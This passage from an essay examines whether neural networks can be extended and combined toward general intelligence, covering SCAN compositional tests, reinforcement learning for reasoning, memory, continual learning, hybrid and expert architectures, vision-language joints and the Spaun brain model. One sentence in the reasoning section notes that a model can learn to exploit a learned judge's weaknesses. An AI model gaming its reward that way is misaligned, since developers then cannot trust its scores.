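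A recurrent network can represent this kind of recombination, but ordinary training rarely produces the weights needed for it. Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (*Memorize or generalize?*, 2018) used a simpler task with eight arbitrary tables, each of which converts a string of three bits into another. The network had to apply one table, or two in succession. When the researchers specified what the hidden state should contain at each step, the network got 96 per cent of all tasks right, although it had never practised two tables in succession. They then trained 50,000 networks from inputs and correct outputs alone, this time with some practice on pairs of tables. Only about 2 per cent got more than 80 per cent of the unseen cases right.

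### Practice in invented languages

In their 2017 paper, Lake and Baroni suggested, among other remedies, training a network in many different settings with similar rules so that it would learn how to learn. They did this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), using a standard transformer with only 1.4 million weights.

Each round of training used a newly invented language. The network received some commands with their answers and then had to answer a new command. Memorising word meanings was useless because they changed each round, so the network had to work them out from the examples and combine them. Its weights stayed fixed during the test.

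People took the same test. In one version, "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant repeating the preceding circle three times, so "dax fep" meant three red circles. After 14 examples, people gave exactly the right answer 80.7 per cent of the time and the network 82.4 per cent. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5 per cent and the network 77.8 per cent. These figures come from 25 people and the most systematic of ten training runs, so they support only the claim that the network matched people's performance on this one task.

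The evidence that the network behaves like people is weaker. It made some of the same kinds of errors as people, such as turning each word into one circle, but Lake and Baroni had included such errors in its training at about the human rate. Even so, this error made up 56.3 per cent of the network's errors and 24.4 per cent of people's.

On SCAN, a similar procedure reduced the error rate for new combinations with "jump" from 99.27 to 0.22 per cent, but the network got every command in the length test wrong. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new problem resembles those used in training. The method is a modification because it changes only the training and keeps a standard architecture.

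### Long commands since then

Large language models have produced both the best and some of the worst results on the length test. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) used a version of GPT-3 trained to write code, without training it further. They gave it 8 examples of how to split a long command into shorter ones and 14 of how to turn commands into actions. The model then solved the shorter commands in order, with its earlier answers included in the prompt.

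Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, trained two newer models on the SCAN commands themselves. They first trained each model to imitate correct answers, then rewarded it when its own answers were correct.

| Model | Method | Correct on the length test |
|---|---|---|
| Best recurrent network, 2017 | Training on 16,990 commands | 20.8% |
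| GPT-3 code model, 2022 | 14 worked examples | 16.2% |
| GPT-3 code model, 2022 | The same, plus 8 examples of splitting commands | 99.7% |
| Small transformer, 2023 | Meta-learning | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2026 | Imitating correct answers | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2026 | The same, then rewards for correct answers | 18.5–23.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 2026 | Imitating correct answers | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 2026 | The same, then rewards for correct answers | 21.8–22.7% |

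The recurrent network in the first row had a single layer of 50 units. Models with billions of weights did little better when trained directly on the task, so size alone hardly helped here.

The model that scored 99.7 per cent had human help. Zhou and colleagues chose examples that covered the meaning of every SCAN command, and they also worked out how to split the commands. The model followed this plan extremely well, but finding such a plan is part of the missing ability. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.59 per cent on SCAN for a system trained on random grammars, but that system also had help, because it receives a specification of SCAN's grammar. According to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?* (2025), many other near-perfect methods require extra training data or drastic changes in architecture that nobody has shown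 to work beyond such tests.

*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) argues that many such failures come from too little relevant training rather than a missing capacity. It says that a failure that persisted despite plenty of relevant training would refute this claim. The results with 32 combinations of "jump" fit the argument, but they don't answer the critics' complaint that the networks need too much data.

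### Training a model to reason

Chain of thought can in theory let a transformer carry out longer sequences of steps than it otherwise could, but in practice it is hard to get a model to write steps that help. Since 2024 developers have mainly done this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results without showing it what to write.

In a common version, called group relative policy optimization, the model makes several attempts at a problem with a known answer. A program gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each attempt then gets a score

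A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt a score of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. Over many problems, the model writes more of whatever tends to precede a right answer, even though the program doesn't score the steps.

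The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method for its model R1-Zero. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that fixed rules alone determined the rewards, which were given for correct answers and following the required format. DeepSeek did not use a second network as the judge because a model can learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company also gave up on rewarding individual steps, partly because it is hard to define a step and to tell whether it is correct.

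*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during this training. Majority voting raised it to 86.7 per cent. But the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of written examples and added a reward for keeping to one language. R1 scored 79.8 per cent, compared with 39.2 per cent for DeepSeek's ordinary model V3, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that it did better than the average human competitor.

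This was also a modification. The architecture did not change, and both reinforcement learning and chain of thought were already known.

*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that, with this method, the model learns nothing from a problem if all eight attempts fail, because every reward then equals the mean. A model that solves a problem half the time will almost always produce both right and wrong answers in eight attempts, but if it solves the problem once in a hundred attempts, only about 8 per cent of groups of eight will contain a right answer.

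*Frontier Learning* (2026) focuses on training models with problems at the edge of what they can do. In one experiment, Olmo 3, a model with seven billion weights, trained for 500 steps on a puzzle called Largest Island. It scored 84.0 per cent on medium puzzles and 47.2 per cent on hard ones, compared with 54.0 and 18.2 per cent for the best results from other training methods. Those methods stopped producing improvement after about 200 steps. The experiment covers only one puzzle and one fairly small model, but it suggests that some apparent limits come from the choice of practice problems.

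### Reasoning over many steps

Learning each step separately is often not enough. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to edit lists and other data structures. For example, a model may have to start with 1, 2, 3, insert a 4 before the 3, delete the 1 and insert a 5 after the 2, which gives 2, 5, 4, 3.

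Training models on single operations made them better at those operations but did not reliably help with sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The gap was largest for tasks in which several lines of work split and later merge. Models trained on the separate skills performed them almost perfectly, but their accuracy on the larger merging tasks fell almost to zero.

He and colleagues give two reasons. Errors add up, so a model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time completes thirty steps correctly only about 55 per cent of the time. Situations in the middle of a long task may also differ from those in the single-step training. Both reasons count against training abilities separately and combining them afterwards.

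In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested two much stronger models on a hidden formula made of many small terms. Each model received the terms found so far and 32 examples of the formula's output, and had to pick the next term from 220 possibilities. It first had to cancel the effect of the known terms in each example, which could require about 4,000 small checks when 127 terms were known. Both models used high reasoning effort, with and without the ability to write and run code.

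| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol alone | GPT-5.6 Sol with code | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four of the six failures in the bottom row for GPT-5.6 Sol with code were server errors. The models could evidently work out a solution and program it, but they could not reliably carry out thousands of steps in text. Few people could either, so the result hardly counts against a performance match. It does mean that chain of thought is not a dependable substitute for a computer.

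In *Capturing advanced human cognitive abilities with deep neural networks* (2022), McClelland set the goal of building networks that recognise an unsolved problem and work on it for weeks or years, as Newton and Darwin did. He thought they would need practice in pursuing explicit goals, and guessed they would also need several innovations beyond the transformer. Reinforcement learning gives networks some of that practice, but people usually still choose the problems and define success.

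### Memory that a network can read and write

Another complaint is that networks lack a separate memory. In 2017 Lake and Baroni suggested that adding one might help a network store variables and learn abstract rules. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka at DeepMind had already built such a system in 2014, the Neural Turing Machine, in which a network was connected to a table of numbers that served as its memory.

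The network reads from the table by giving each row i a weight w_i, with all the weights adding up to 1, and taking the weighted mixture of the rows M_i:

read = w_1 M_1 + w_2 M_2 + …

To write, it partly erases each row and then adds something new:

new M_i = M_i × (1 − w_i e) + w_i a

Here e sets how much to erase and a is the new content. Suppose two rows contain 4 and 9, and their weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Reading gives 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 9 = 4.5. Writing with e = 1 and a = 7 changes the first row to 0.4 + 6.3 = 6.7 and the second to 8.1 + 0.7 = 8.8. The first row is close to 7 and the second has changed only slightly.

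The network reads from and writes to a weighted mixture of memory rows, where an ordinary computer would use exactly one. A small change in the weights causes a small change in the result, so gradient descent can train the whole system. The network can choose rows by their content, as attention does, or move to a neighbouring row, which lets it step through a list.

This family includes the recurrent network with a tape that passed 11 of the 15 tasks set by Delétang and colleagues. Like older recurrent networks, these networks are slow to train on long texts. The transformer uses the same reading operation but does not overwrite its memory.

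Retrieval from stored text applies the same idea to whole documents. A network converts each passage in a collection, and the user's question, into lists of numbers. The system finds the passages whose numbers best match those of the question and adds their text to the language model's input. Replacing a document is enough to update this memory, though it supplies facts more readily than skills.

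### Weights that change during use

Some newer networks store information by changing some of their weights as they process input. Titans, which researchers at Google introduced at the end of 2024, contains a small network that serves as a memory. For each token, the system produces a key k and a value v, then uses a step of gradient descent to train the memory network to predict v from k. The larger the prediction error, the more the memory changes, so surprising tokens have more effect on it. The memory's weights also decay gradually, which makes room for new information.

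In the simplest case, the memory is a single grid of weights M, and its output is Mk. The error is ½(Mk − v)², summed over the numbers in v, and a gradient step of size β gives

new M = M − β(Mk − v)kᵀ = M(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

This is the DeltaNet rule with the multiplication written in the opposite order. The hidden state can also be seen as a set of weights being trained. Widrow and Hoff published essentially this correction rule in 1960. Titans uses a memory with more layers and adds momentum, so that one surprise also affects how the next few tokens are stored. It counts here as a modification because it rearranges known operations.

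Nested learning, which some of the same researchers proposed in 2025, extends the idea by updating weights at several speeds. Some weights change very often, others only after a longer stretch of text, and others only during the main training. Recent input can then change the fast weights without immediately affecting what is stored in the slow ones. The published tests used models that are small by current standards, so they do not show that the method would give a large model a reliable long-term memory.

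### Learning without forgetting

Remembering a long document is easier than continual learning, in which a system keeps acquiring knowledge or skills after its main training. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) lists long-term memory among the requirements for AGI, meaning that a system should remember earlier problems and solutions so that it does not repeat its mistakes.

Ordinary training makes this difficult. Suppose a network multiplies two inputs by the weights w_1 and w_2 and adds the results. It first learns that the input (1, 1) should give 2, and gradient descent from zero sets both weights to 1. It then learns that (1, 0) should give 3. Only w_1 affects this answer, so training raises w_1 to 3 and leaves w_2 at 1. The network now gives 4 for (1, 1) instead of 2. The weights 3 and −1 would have been right for both inputs, but the second round of training had no example that would lower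 w_2.

To keep a network from forgetting earlier tasks as it learns new ones, engineers can mix old examples into the new training, penalise changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks, or add new weights and leave the old ones fixed. Each of these modifications has drawbacks. For instance, repeating old examples takes time, and protecting many weights leaves fewer that can change to fit new tasks.

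In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues measured how much a language model forgets when it learns new facts. Training all of the model's weights on the new facts lowered its score on an older set of factual questions by 89 per cent. A common method that trains only a small number of added weights lowered the score by 71 per cent. Their own method, which changes only the memory entries that the new facts use unusually heavily, lowered it by 11 per cent, and the model learned the new facts equally well.

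That is a large improvement, but if the 11 per cent fall recurred and the losses compounded, ten rounds would leave about 31 per cent of the original score. The experiment also tested only facts, while a new employee has to learn procedures, preferences and exceptions too.

Software can save notes and show them to the model later, which avoids the forgetting that retraining can cause because the model's weights don't change. This may be enough for many jobs, but it is a poor way to acquire a skill that depends on thousands of small adjustments.

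### Predicting the effect of an action

AI Impacts' list also included causal understanding. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. A network trained only on barometer readings and weather records could predict storms well without representing the difference between predicting and causing, which a person needs to represent in order to act on the world.

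A learned world model is a network that takes the present situation and a possible action and predicts what will happen next. A system with such a model can predict the results of several plans before acting and choose the best. If it can also act and observe the outcome, it gets direct evidence about causes.

This approach has had some successes. Dreamer, a system that learns by practising inside its own world model, learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It was then used to plan how robot arms would pick up and place objects in two laboratories that had supplied none of those recordings. Moving objects on a table still requires only a small part of what people understand about the physical world. World models combine familiar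 networks with prediction and planning, so they too are modifications.

Language models learn about causes mostly from descriptions. *MechReasoner* (2026) tested nine of them on 1,120 questions about how simple physical systems work. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 60.9 per cent, followed by o3 at 32.2 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 at 16.9 per cent. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 79.7 per cent of the questions about consistent states but only 23.1 per cent of those about what is necessary. On every type of question, it scored 19.6 to 75.0 percentage points lower on the most complex systems than on the simplest.

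GPT-5.5 got 65.6 per cent of the individual judgements in the necessity questions right, so many of its wrong answers were partly correct. It had some causal knowledge but often could not apply it throughout a problem. Its large lead over o3 suggests that this ability was still improving.

### Data hunger and transfer

Game-playing programs show how much practice networks may need. Sublime estimates that a person would take about 44,750 years to play the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself. He also writes that AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II very well, could not at first adapt to unfamiliar maps, though even weak human players do this easily.

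Meta-learning is a partial answer. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* explains that training a network on a broad range of tasks can give it a strong inductive bias for solving new ones. The transformer that learned an invented language from 14 examples acquired such a bias by training on a great many other invented languages, so meta-learning moves much of the need for data to an earlier stage. Evolution may have done something similar for people, but nobody knows which training tasks would give a network the bias of a human child.

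### How far "existing tools" can stretch

Every change described here rearranges operations that engineers already knew. Lake and Baroni, who criticized the networks they tested, named the most successful remedy for the "jump" problem six years before they demonstrated it, which helps the case for the modification premise.

However, this rule is lenient enough to count even the transformer as a modification, though most researchers would call it a major invention. Taken to the extreme, the rule would count any future program as a modification, since it will consist of additions and multiplications. AI Impacts excludes qualitatively new ideas, as the definition of prosaic AGI does, but acknowledges that it has not defined "current methods" precisely.

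If people must design part of the solution for every new task, the networks have not acquired the general ability. Reinforcement learning for reasoning requires little design for each task, because the same procedure works for mathematics, programming and puzzles, provided that a program can check the answers. The prompts of Zhou and colleagues supplied much of the solution, because somebody had to work out the structure of SCAN first.

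A code interpreter is an existing tool but not a neural network, so the results of Koplow and colleagues are better evidence about systems built around networks than about networks alone.

A defender can avoid most of these disputes by naming the change before anyone tries it. For continual learning, they might predict that some mixture of repeated examples and weights that change at different speeds will let a model learn a new job over several months without losing its old skills. The modification premise would be false for that ability if large, well-funded attempts with these methods kept failing and success came only from a principle that nobody had described beforehand.

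## Joining networks by training

Engineers can test the joining premise, that separate parts can act as one system, by letting networks pass numbers to each other and training the connections. They have tried this at every level, from single layers to a model of a whole brain, and the results are more mixed when the parts are more independent.

### Alternating layers

A transformer passes one list of numbers per token from layer to layer. Each layer uses these lists to calculate new ones of the same length, then adds them to the old ones. An engineer can therefore replace an attention layer with any other operation that accepts and returns lists of the right length. Hybrid models combine recurrent layers, which keep a compact running memory, with attention layers, which can retrieve exact details.

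Olmo Hybrid allows an unusually clean comparison with an earlier transformer, Olmo 3, because it closely copies that model. Merrill and colleagues replaced three of every four layers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent network. The layers they removed could attend only to a window of recent text, so the hybrid kept every layer that could attend to the whole input. Both models have about seven billion weights and were trained on about six trillion tokens.

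| Test (scores in per cent) | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 |
| Multiple-choice science questions | 64.0 | 67.4 |
| Writing code | 19.6 | 17.1 |
| Finding and using details in 4,000 tokens | 95.8 | 92.8 |
| The same in 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 76.9 |

The first three rows show the models after the main stage of training, and the last two after further training on long texts. The hybrid's weakness in code disappeared after a second stage of training. Merrill and colleagues report a gain of 14.1 points on the longest texts, but 8.1 of those points came only when they also removed the transformer's position signals.

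The hybrid also needed less data, reaching the same accuracy as Olmo 3 on the MMLU exam with 49 per cent fewer training tokens. In the scaling law that Merrill and colleagues fitted to smaller models, the data term is B/D^0.22, where D is the number of training tokens and B is 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. To make the two terms equal, the hybrid needs (83.7/94.9)^(1/0.22), or about 0.56, times as many tokens. But the largest models in that fit had only about a billion weights. When Merrill and colleagues projected the loss for much more computation, the range of uncertainty included no advantage for the hybrid.

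Merrill and colleagues also proved that hybrids can solve some problems, related to running computer code, that neither kind of layer can solve alone. Suppose a program swaps the contents of its variables many times and then uses one of them to look up an entry in a long table. A recurrent layer suits the swaps, and an attention layer suits the lookup. They hypothesize that ordinary text contains many small tasks, some of which one architecture or the other can't do, so a hybrid can learn more of them from the same data. If they are right, joining two architectures can add abilities that neither had, which is more than the joining premise requires.

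Researchers still choose how many layers of each kind to use by trial and error. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a test of several ratios for the language model Kimi Linear. Three recurrent layers per attention layer gave a perplexity of 5.65, equal numbers 5.66, seven to one 5.70 and attention alone 5.77. These differences are tiny, but equal numbers would double the share of layers that store the whole text. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) found that adding attention layers hardly changed how well hybrids modelled language but made them much better at retrieving details. At three to one, most hybrids came close to a pure transformer at retrieval or did better.

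Not all developers use that ratio. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports 20 recurrent and 7 attention layers in Kimi Linear and 45 and 15 in the largest Qwen 3.5, but 54 and 10 in the larger version of Nemotron-H. A mixture can also omit recurrence. The *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that Gemma 3 and MiMo-V2-Flash alternate attention to nearby text with attention to all of it.

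A hybrid can also run both operations side by side within a layer. The small Falcon model in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) has 36 blocks, each with a Mamba path and an attention path that receive the same input. In *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025), Bae, Acun and colleagues compared this arrangement with alternating layers in models of up to three billion weights. Both kinds of hybrid beat pure transformers and pure Mamba models by up to 2.9 per cent in accuracy, and the side-by-side version had the best balance of quality and speed.

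Once the two kinds of layer have trained together, they depend on each other. *What Broke & Why* reports that removing the recurrent layers from a trained hybrid multiplied its perplexity by more than 35,000, while removing the attention layers multiplied it by about 82. It concludes that the recurrent layers are the backbone of the model. But in a three-to-one hybrid, removing the recurrent layers takes out three times as many layers as removing the attention layers, and the model is useless in either case.

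Hybrids are good evidence that architectures with opposite weaknesses can work together. They are weaker evidence that different abilities can be joined, because both kinds of layer are trained on the same task, predicting text, and usually trained together from the start.

### Mixtures of experts

Between its attention layers, a transformer has plain layers of units that process each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces each of these with several small networks, the experts, and a router that decides which of them process the token. In a common version, the router multiplies the token's list of numbers x by a grid of weights to get a score s_i for each expert. It turns the scores into proportions

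g_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + …)

and adds up the outputs E_i(x) of the few experts with the highest proportions:

output = sum of g_i × E_i(x) over the chosen experts

Suppose four experts get scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The proportions are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If the layer uses the best two, and they return 10 and 20, the output is 0.64 × 10 + 0.24 × 20 = 11.2. The layer doesn't run the other two experts for this token. A model can therefore have many weights but use only a fraction of them for each token, which is the main reason developers like the design.

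Each expert in these networks processes individual tokens, so it is not a faculty such as memory or planning, despite what the word "expert" suggests. The router chooses again for every token in every layer that has experts, so one short sentence can pass through dozens of combinations of them. Planning a journey takes many tokens and all the layers, so no single expert could do it. Engineers also usually add a penalty to the training error when some experts get much more work than others. This keeps the hardware busy, but there is no reason to think that human abilities divide into equal shares.

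The experts' roles come from training, and roles chosen by people can be worse. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained networks on text and images, with eight experts per layer and one in use for each token. Networks whose router learned which expert to use did clearly better than those in which the researchers sent all image tokens to one expert and all text tokens to another.

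Training led experts to specialise in text or images, but only in part of the network. Shukor and colleagues scored each expert's specialisation as 1 − H, where H is the entropy of its mixture of text and image tokens. An expert that gets equal numbers of both scores 0, one that gets 90 per cent of one kind scores about 0.53, and one that gets only one kind scores 1. The average score was high in the first and last layers and lower in the middle, where experts processed a more even mix of text and images. Separate vision and language modules throughout the network would have prevented this sharing.

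### Connecting vision to language

Sight and language are closer to what psychologists call faculties, and engineers often do train separate networks for them. A vision encoder is a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers, typically one list for each patch of the picture. A language model cannot use these lists directly, because they have the wrong length and their numbers don't correspond to anything it learned in training. Engineers usually solve this with a learned projection, a grid of weights P that turns each patch's list v into a list t = Pv of the length the language model uses for a token. The model then processes these new lists along with the words of the question.

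The projection P can be small. If the encoder describes a patch with 1,000 numbers and the language model uses 4,000 numbers per token, P has four million weights, compared with billions in the language model. Shukor and colleagues note that networks trained separately on pictures and on text often need surprisingly little adaptation to work together. This is one of the best results for the premise that networks can be joined, because neither network was trained with the other.

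*Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the full dimensions of a connection of this type, although this one links a vision network to small reasoning networks rather than to a language model.

| Stage | Dimensions | Numbers in total |
|---|---|---|
| Picture (three colours) | 3 × 224 × 224 | 150,528 |
| Output of the vision network | 1024 × 14 × 14 | 200,704 |
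| After the learned joint | 128 × 14 × 14 | 25,088 |

The vision network had already learned to recognise objects in photographs, and its weights stayed fixed. Only the joint, two convolutional layers with about 1.3 million weights, had to learn what to pass on. It reduced the description of each cell in a 14 × 14 grid over the picture from 1,024 numbers to 128.

The arrangement with a separate encoder is called late fusion, because pictures and words are combined only after the encoder has processed the pictures. In early fusion, a single network receives both from the start. Shukor and colleagues used early fusion with no vision encoder. They cut each picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each patch has 588 numbers, which one layer of weights turned into a token.

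They trained 457 networks, most with between 0.3 and 4 billion weights, to find out which design scales better. All the networks, including the encoders in the late-fusion ones, started from random weights. The two designs improved at almost the same rate, with the loss falling by about 11 per cent for each tenfold increase in computation. Early-fusion networks trained faster, used less memory and did slightly better at small sizes. After some extra training on questions about pictures, the early-fusion network averaged 47.6 per cent on five tests and the late-fusion network 46.8 per cent. Adding experts raised the early-fusion average to 48.2 per cent.

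Starting from a trained network still reduces the amount of further training needed. In another experiment, Shukor and colleagues compared networks trained from scratch with one that started from a language model already trained on more than two trillion tokens. The networks trained from scratch caught up on picture captions within 100 billion tokens, but they might need up to a trillion to catch up on plain text and on documents that mix text with pictures.

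So for sight and language, engineers can join separate networks or train one network on everything, and neither design is inherently better in quality. For these two abilities, the claim doesn't depend on the premise that separate networks can be joined. However, the experiments used small pictures. Doubling the height and width would give 1,024 patches instead of 256, and Shukor and colleagues expect that early fusion may need new methods to handle the increase. They also acknowledge that nobody knows whether their formulas hold for extremely large models.

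### A different network for each question

A projection always connects the same two networks, but Johnson and colleagues built a system that selects which parts to use for each question. It answers questions about CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes of cubes, balls and cylinders. An LSTM turns each question into a program, which is a list of functions to carry out. For "How many cubes are left of the red ball?", the program might take the scene, keep what is red, keep the balls, look to the left, keep the cubes and count them.

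Each function has its own small network, or module. All the modules take in and return a grid of 128 × 14 × 14 numbers, so the system can plug any of them into any other. A final network turns the last grid into an answer. The researchers chose the functions, but the modules learned how to perform them from the programs and the right answers. Swapping the module for "purple" with the one for "blue" changed which objects the system responded to, so the modules had evidently learned their intended roles.

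| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| LSTM that reads the question but does not see the picture | 47.0% |
| Best ordinary network, with attention to parts of the picture | 73.2% |
| Modules, 9,000 example programs | 88.6% |
| People | 92.6% |
| Modules, 18,000 example programs | 95.4% |
| Modules, 700,000 example programs | 96.9% |

The human figure comes from paid online workers who answered a smaller set of questions. Given enough example programs, the system exceeded human performance on this one task. The questions use about 450,000 different programs, so 18,000 examples cover at most 4 per cent of them. The system must therefore have learned something about how programs fit together.

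The system was less accurate on longer chains. After training on questions with short programs, it got 95.9 per cent of short questions right but only 55.3 per cent of long ones, compared with 64.3 per cent for the best ordinary network. The LSTM tended to produce programs that were too short. More training that included long questions, but no further example programs, raised the score on long questions to 77.8 per cent. On questions that people wrote to be hard for a robot, the system scored 54.0 per cent at first and 66.6 per cent after training on such questions. It could not answer some of them because it lacked the necessary module, such as one for finding an object with a unique shape. Johnson and colleagues describe discovering new modules without example programs as an open problem.

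The advocate in the 2017 exchange about whether all the parts exist offered this system as an example of machine thinking. The exchange followed Sarah Constantin's essay *distinctions in types of thought* (2017). Constantin was surprised by how well the system did until she noticed that its training included the programs as well as the answers. She thought it had learned to recognise patterns in examples of reasoning rather than to reason. She argued that people learn from what others say and do, but never get "raw downloads of thinking processes" from another brain.

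The advocate thought this was an evasion. Networks had already learned to turn fuzzy calculations into definite answers, as in Go, and he thought it made little difference that this network's answers were programs. Learning internal steps seemed to him the same kind of task as learning where to direct attention. He conceded that it was not obvious how a network could learn to write programs efficiently.

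Constantin's objection is sound for this system. Halving the number of example programs from 18,000 to 9,000 lowered its score by almost seven points, and Johnson and colleagues write that it needs some of them in practice. The reply was more accurate as a prediction. DeepSeek's R1-Zero later improved its written reasoning through rewards for right answers and correct format, with no examples of the steps during that stage. However, it began as a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which presumably contained many worked solutions.

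### A brain model assembled by hand

Spaun is the most ambitious system of this kind to come from neuroscience. It has 2.5 million simulated neurons, about one for every 34,000 in a human brain, according to *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith, 2012). *Large-Scale Synthesis of Functional Spiking Neural Circuits* (Stewart and Eliasmith, 2014) puts the number of connections at 60 billion. Spaun receives small pictures of digits and other characters and answers by drawing with a simulated arm.

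The same model performs eight tasks without modification. It copies a digit in the original handwriting, recognises digits, learns which of three options gives the most reward, repeats a list, counts, answers questions about a list, completes a pattern of symbols after a few examples, and solves puzzles like those in a common intelligence test. It identifies the next task from a picture of the letter A and a number.

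Some of the model's parts correspond to stages of sight and movement. Others hold memories, find relationships, evaluate rewards or convert information from one form to another. A part modelled on the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, selects the next action and controls which parts may send information to which. For example, when a question mark appears after a list, this part switches the model from storing the list to recalling it.

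Spaun's parts can exchange information because they all use the same format, a compressed list of numbers that stands for something, such as the digit 2. Eliasmith calls these lists semantic pointers. To store a list of digits, Spaun combines each digit's pointer with its position and adds up the results. In a simplified version, each pointer has three numbers, which shift one place to the right for a digit in position 1 and two places for a digit in position 2. Numbers that shift past the end return to the front.

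TWO = (3, 1, 2), which in position 1 becomes (2, 3, 1)

FIVE = (0, 4, 1), which in position 2 becomes (4, 1, 0)

Memory = (2, 3, 1) + (4, 1, 0) = (6, 4, 1)

To recall position 1, the model moves the numbers in memory one place back, which gives (4, 1, 6). The result is TWO with FIVE still mixed in, so the model compares it with every digit it knows by multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. TWO scores 12 + 1 + 12 = 25 and FIVE scores 0 + 4 + 6 = 10, so the answer is TWO. The same procedure for position 2 gives 17 for TWO and 28 for FIVE. Spaun uses much longer lists of numbers and combines them by convolution, a more general method. Each extra item adds noise to the memory, so longer sequences are harder to recall.

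People show a similar pattern, and both they and Spaun remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. On one test of list memory, 17 of 22 human averages fell within the model's range of uncertainty. Spaun recognised 94 per cent of handwritten digits, compared with about 98 per cent for people. On the simplest kind of pattern puzzle, it scored 88 per cent and people scored 89 per cent. The list memory results are evidence of a behaviour match. Spaun is also closer to a mechanism match than most models, because its parts and connections follow what researchers know of the brain's anatomy.

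Spaun shows that parts with quite different functions can share control, but its designers did most of the joining. They decided what each part should calculate and used optimisation to find the connection weights for it. The weights change during use only in the task with three options. Eliasmith says that Spaun can't learn a completely new task, can't direct its own gaze and knows little apart from the digits 0 to 9. He expects more computing power to remove many of these limits, but somebody may still have to plan the connections for each new ability.

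### Why joining is hard

In the 2016 talk *Deep learning*, Almeida described neural networks as modular in theory but inflexible in practice. According to a summary of the talk, connecting networks would never work for any task without careful systems engineering. The difficulties have at least four sources.

Networks that do the same job can store the same information in different ways. If an engineer shuffles the 64 units in one layer of a network and moves their weights with them, the network works exactly as before, but the layer's first unit may now carry the information its fortieth used to carry. There are about 10^89 such arrangements, and nothing makes two training runs arrive at the same one. This is why Riveland and Pouget's second network did so badly when it received the first network's internal numbers instead of a description in words.

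Large language models have the same problem. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) examines how a second model could use what a first model has stored about a text, instead of reading the text itself. The second model can't load the stored numbers directly, so a translator has to convert them, layer by layer, into the form it uses. For one pair of models, a calculated correction was enough to carry over the state of the recurrent layers. In another pair, the first model had no such state, so the translator had to predict the inputs to the second model's recurrent layers and run their recurrence over the whole text.

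Chris Huyck, who builds agents out of simulated neurons, similarly says that combining subsystems is "not just an API call", meaning that it is harder than having one program send another a request in an agreed format. He notes that networks of neurons come with implicit assumptions, especially when they learn.

Training the parts together avoids this mismatch but lets their tasks interfere. Suppose two tasks share a single weight w, and their errors are (w − 3)² and (w + 1)². At w = 1, the gradients are −4 and 4, which cancel. Training therefore stops with an error of 4 on each task, although separate weights would have brought both errors to zero. A larger network has more room to keep tasks apart, as the network trained on 20 laboratory tasks did with its clusters. The results of Shukor and colleagues fit this explanation, since the advantage of separate experts over ordinary networks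 shrank as the networks grew. But they did not measure whether the gradients for text and pictures conflicted.

Training the parts one after another brings back the problem of forgetting. Johnson and colleagues first trained their system on scenes in which cubes and cylinders each came in only four of the eight colours. It correctly answered 96.6 per cent of questions about such scenes, but only 73.7 per cent when the two shapes swapped colours. Further training on the new scenes raised the second score to 92.7 per cent but lowered the first to 76.1 per cent. Using modules therefore did not by itself prevent forgetting. The researchers think that training on both kinds of scene together, a familiar remedy, would probably have helped.

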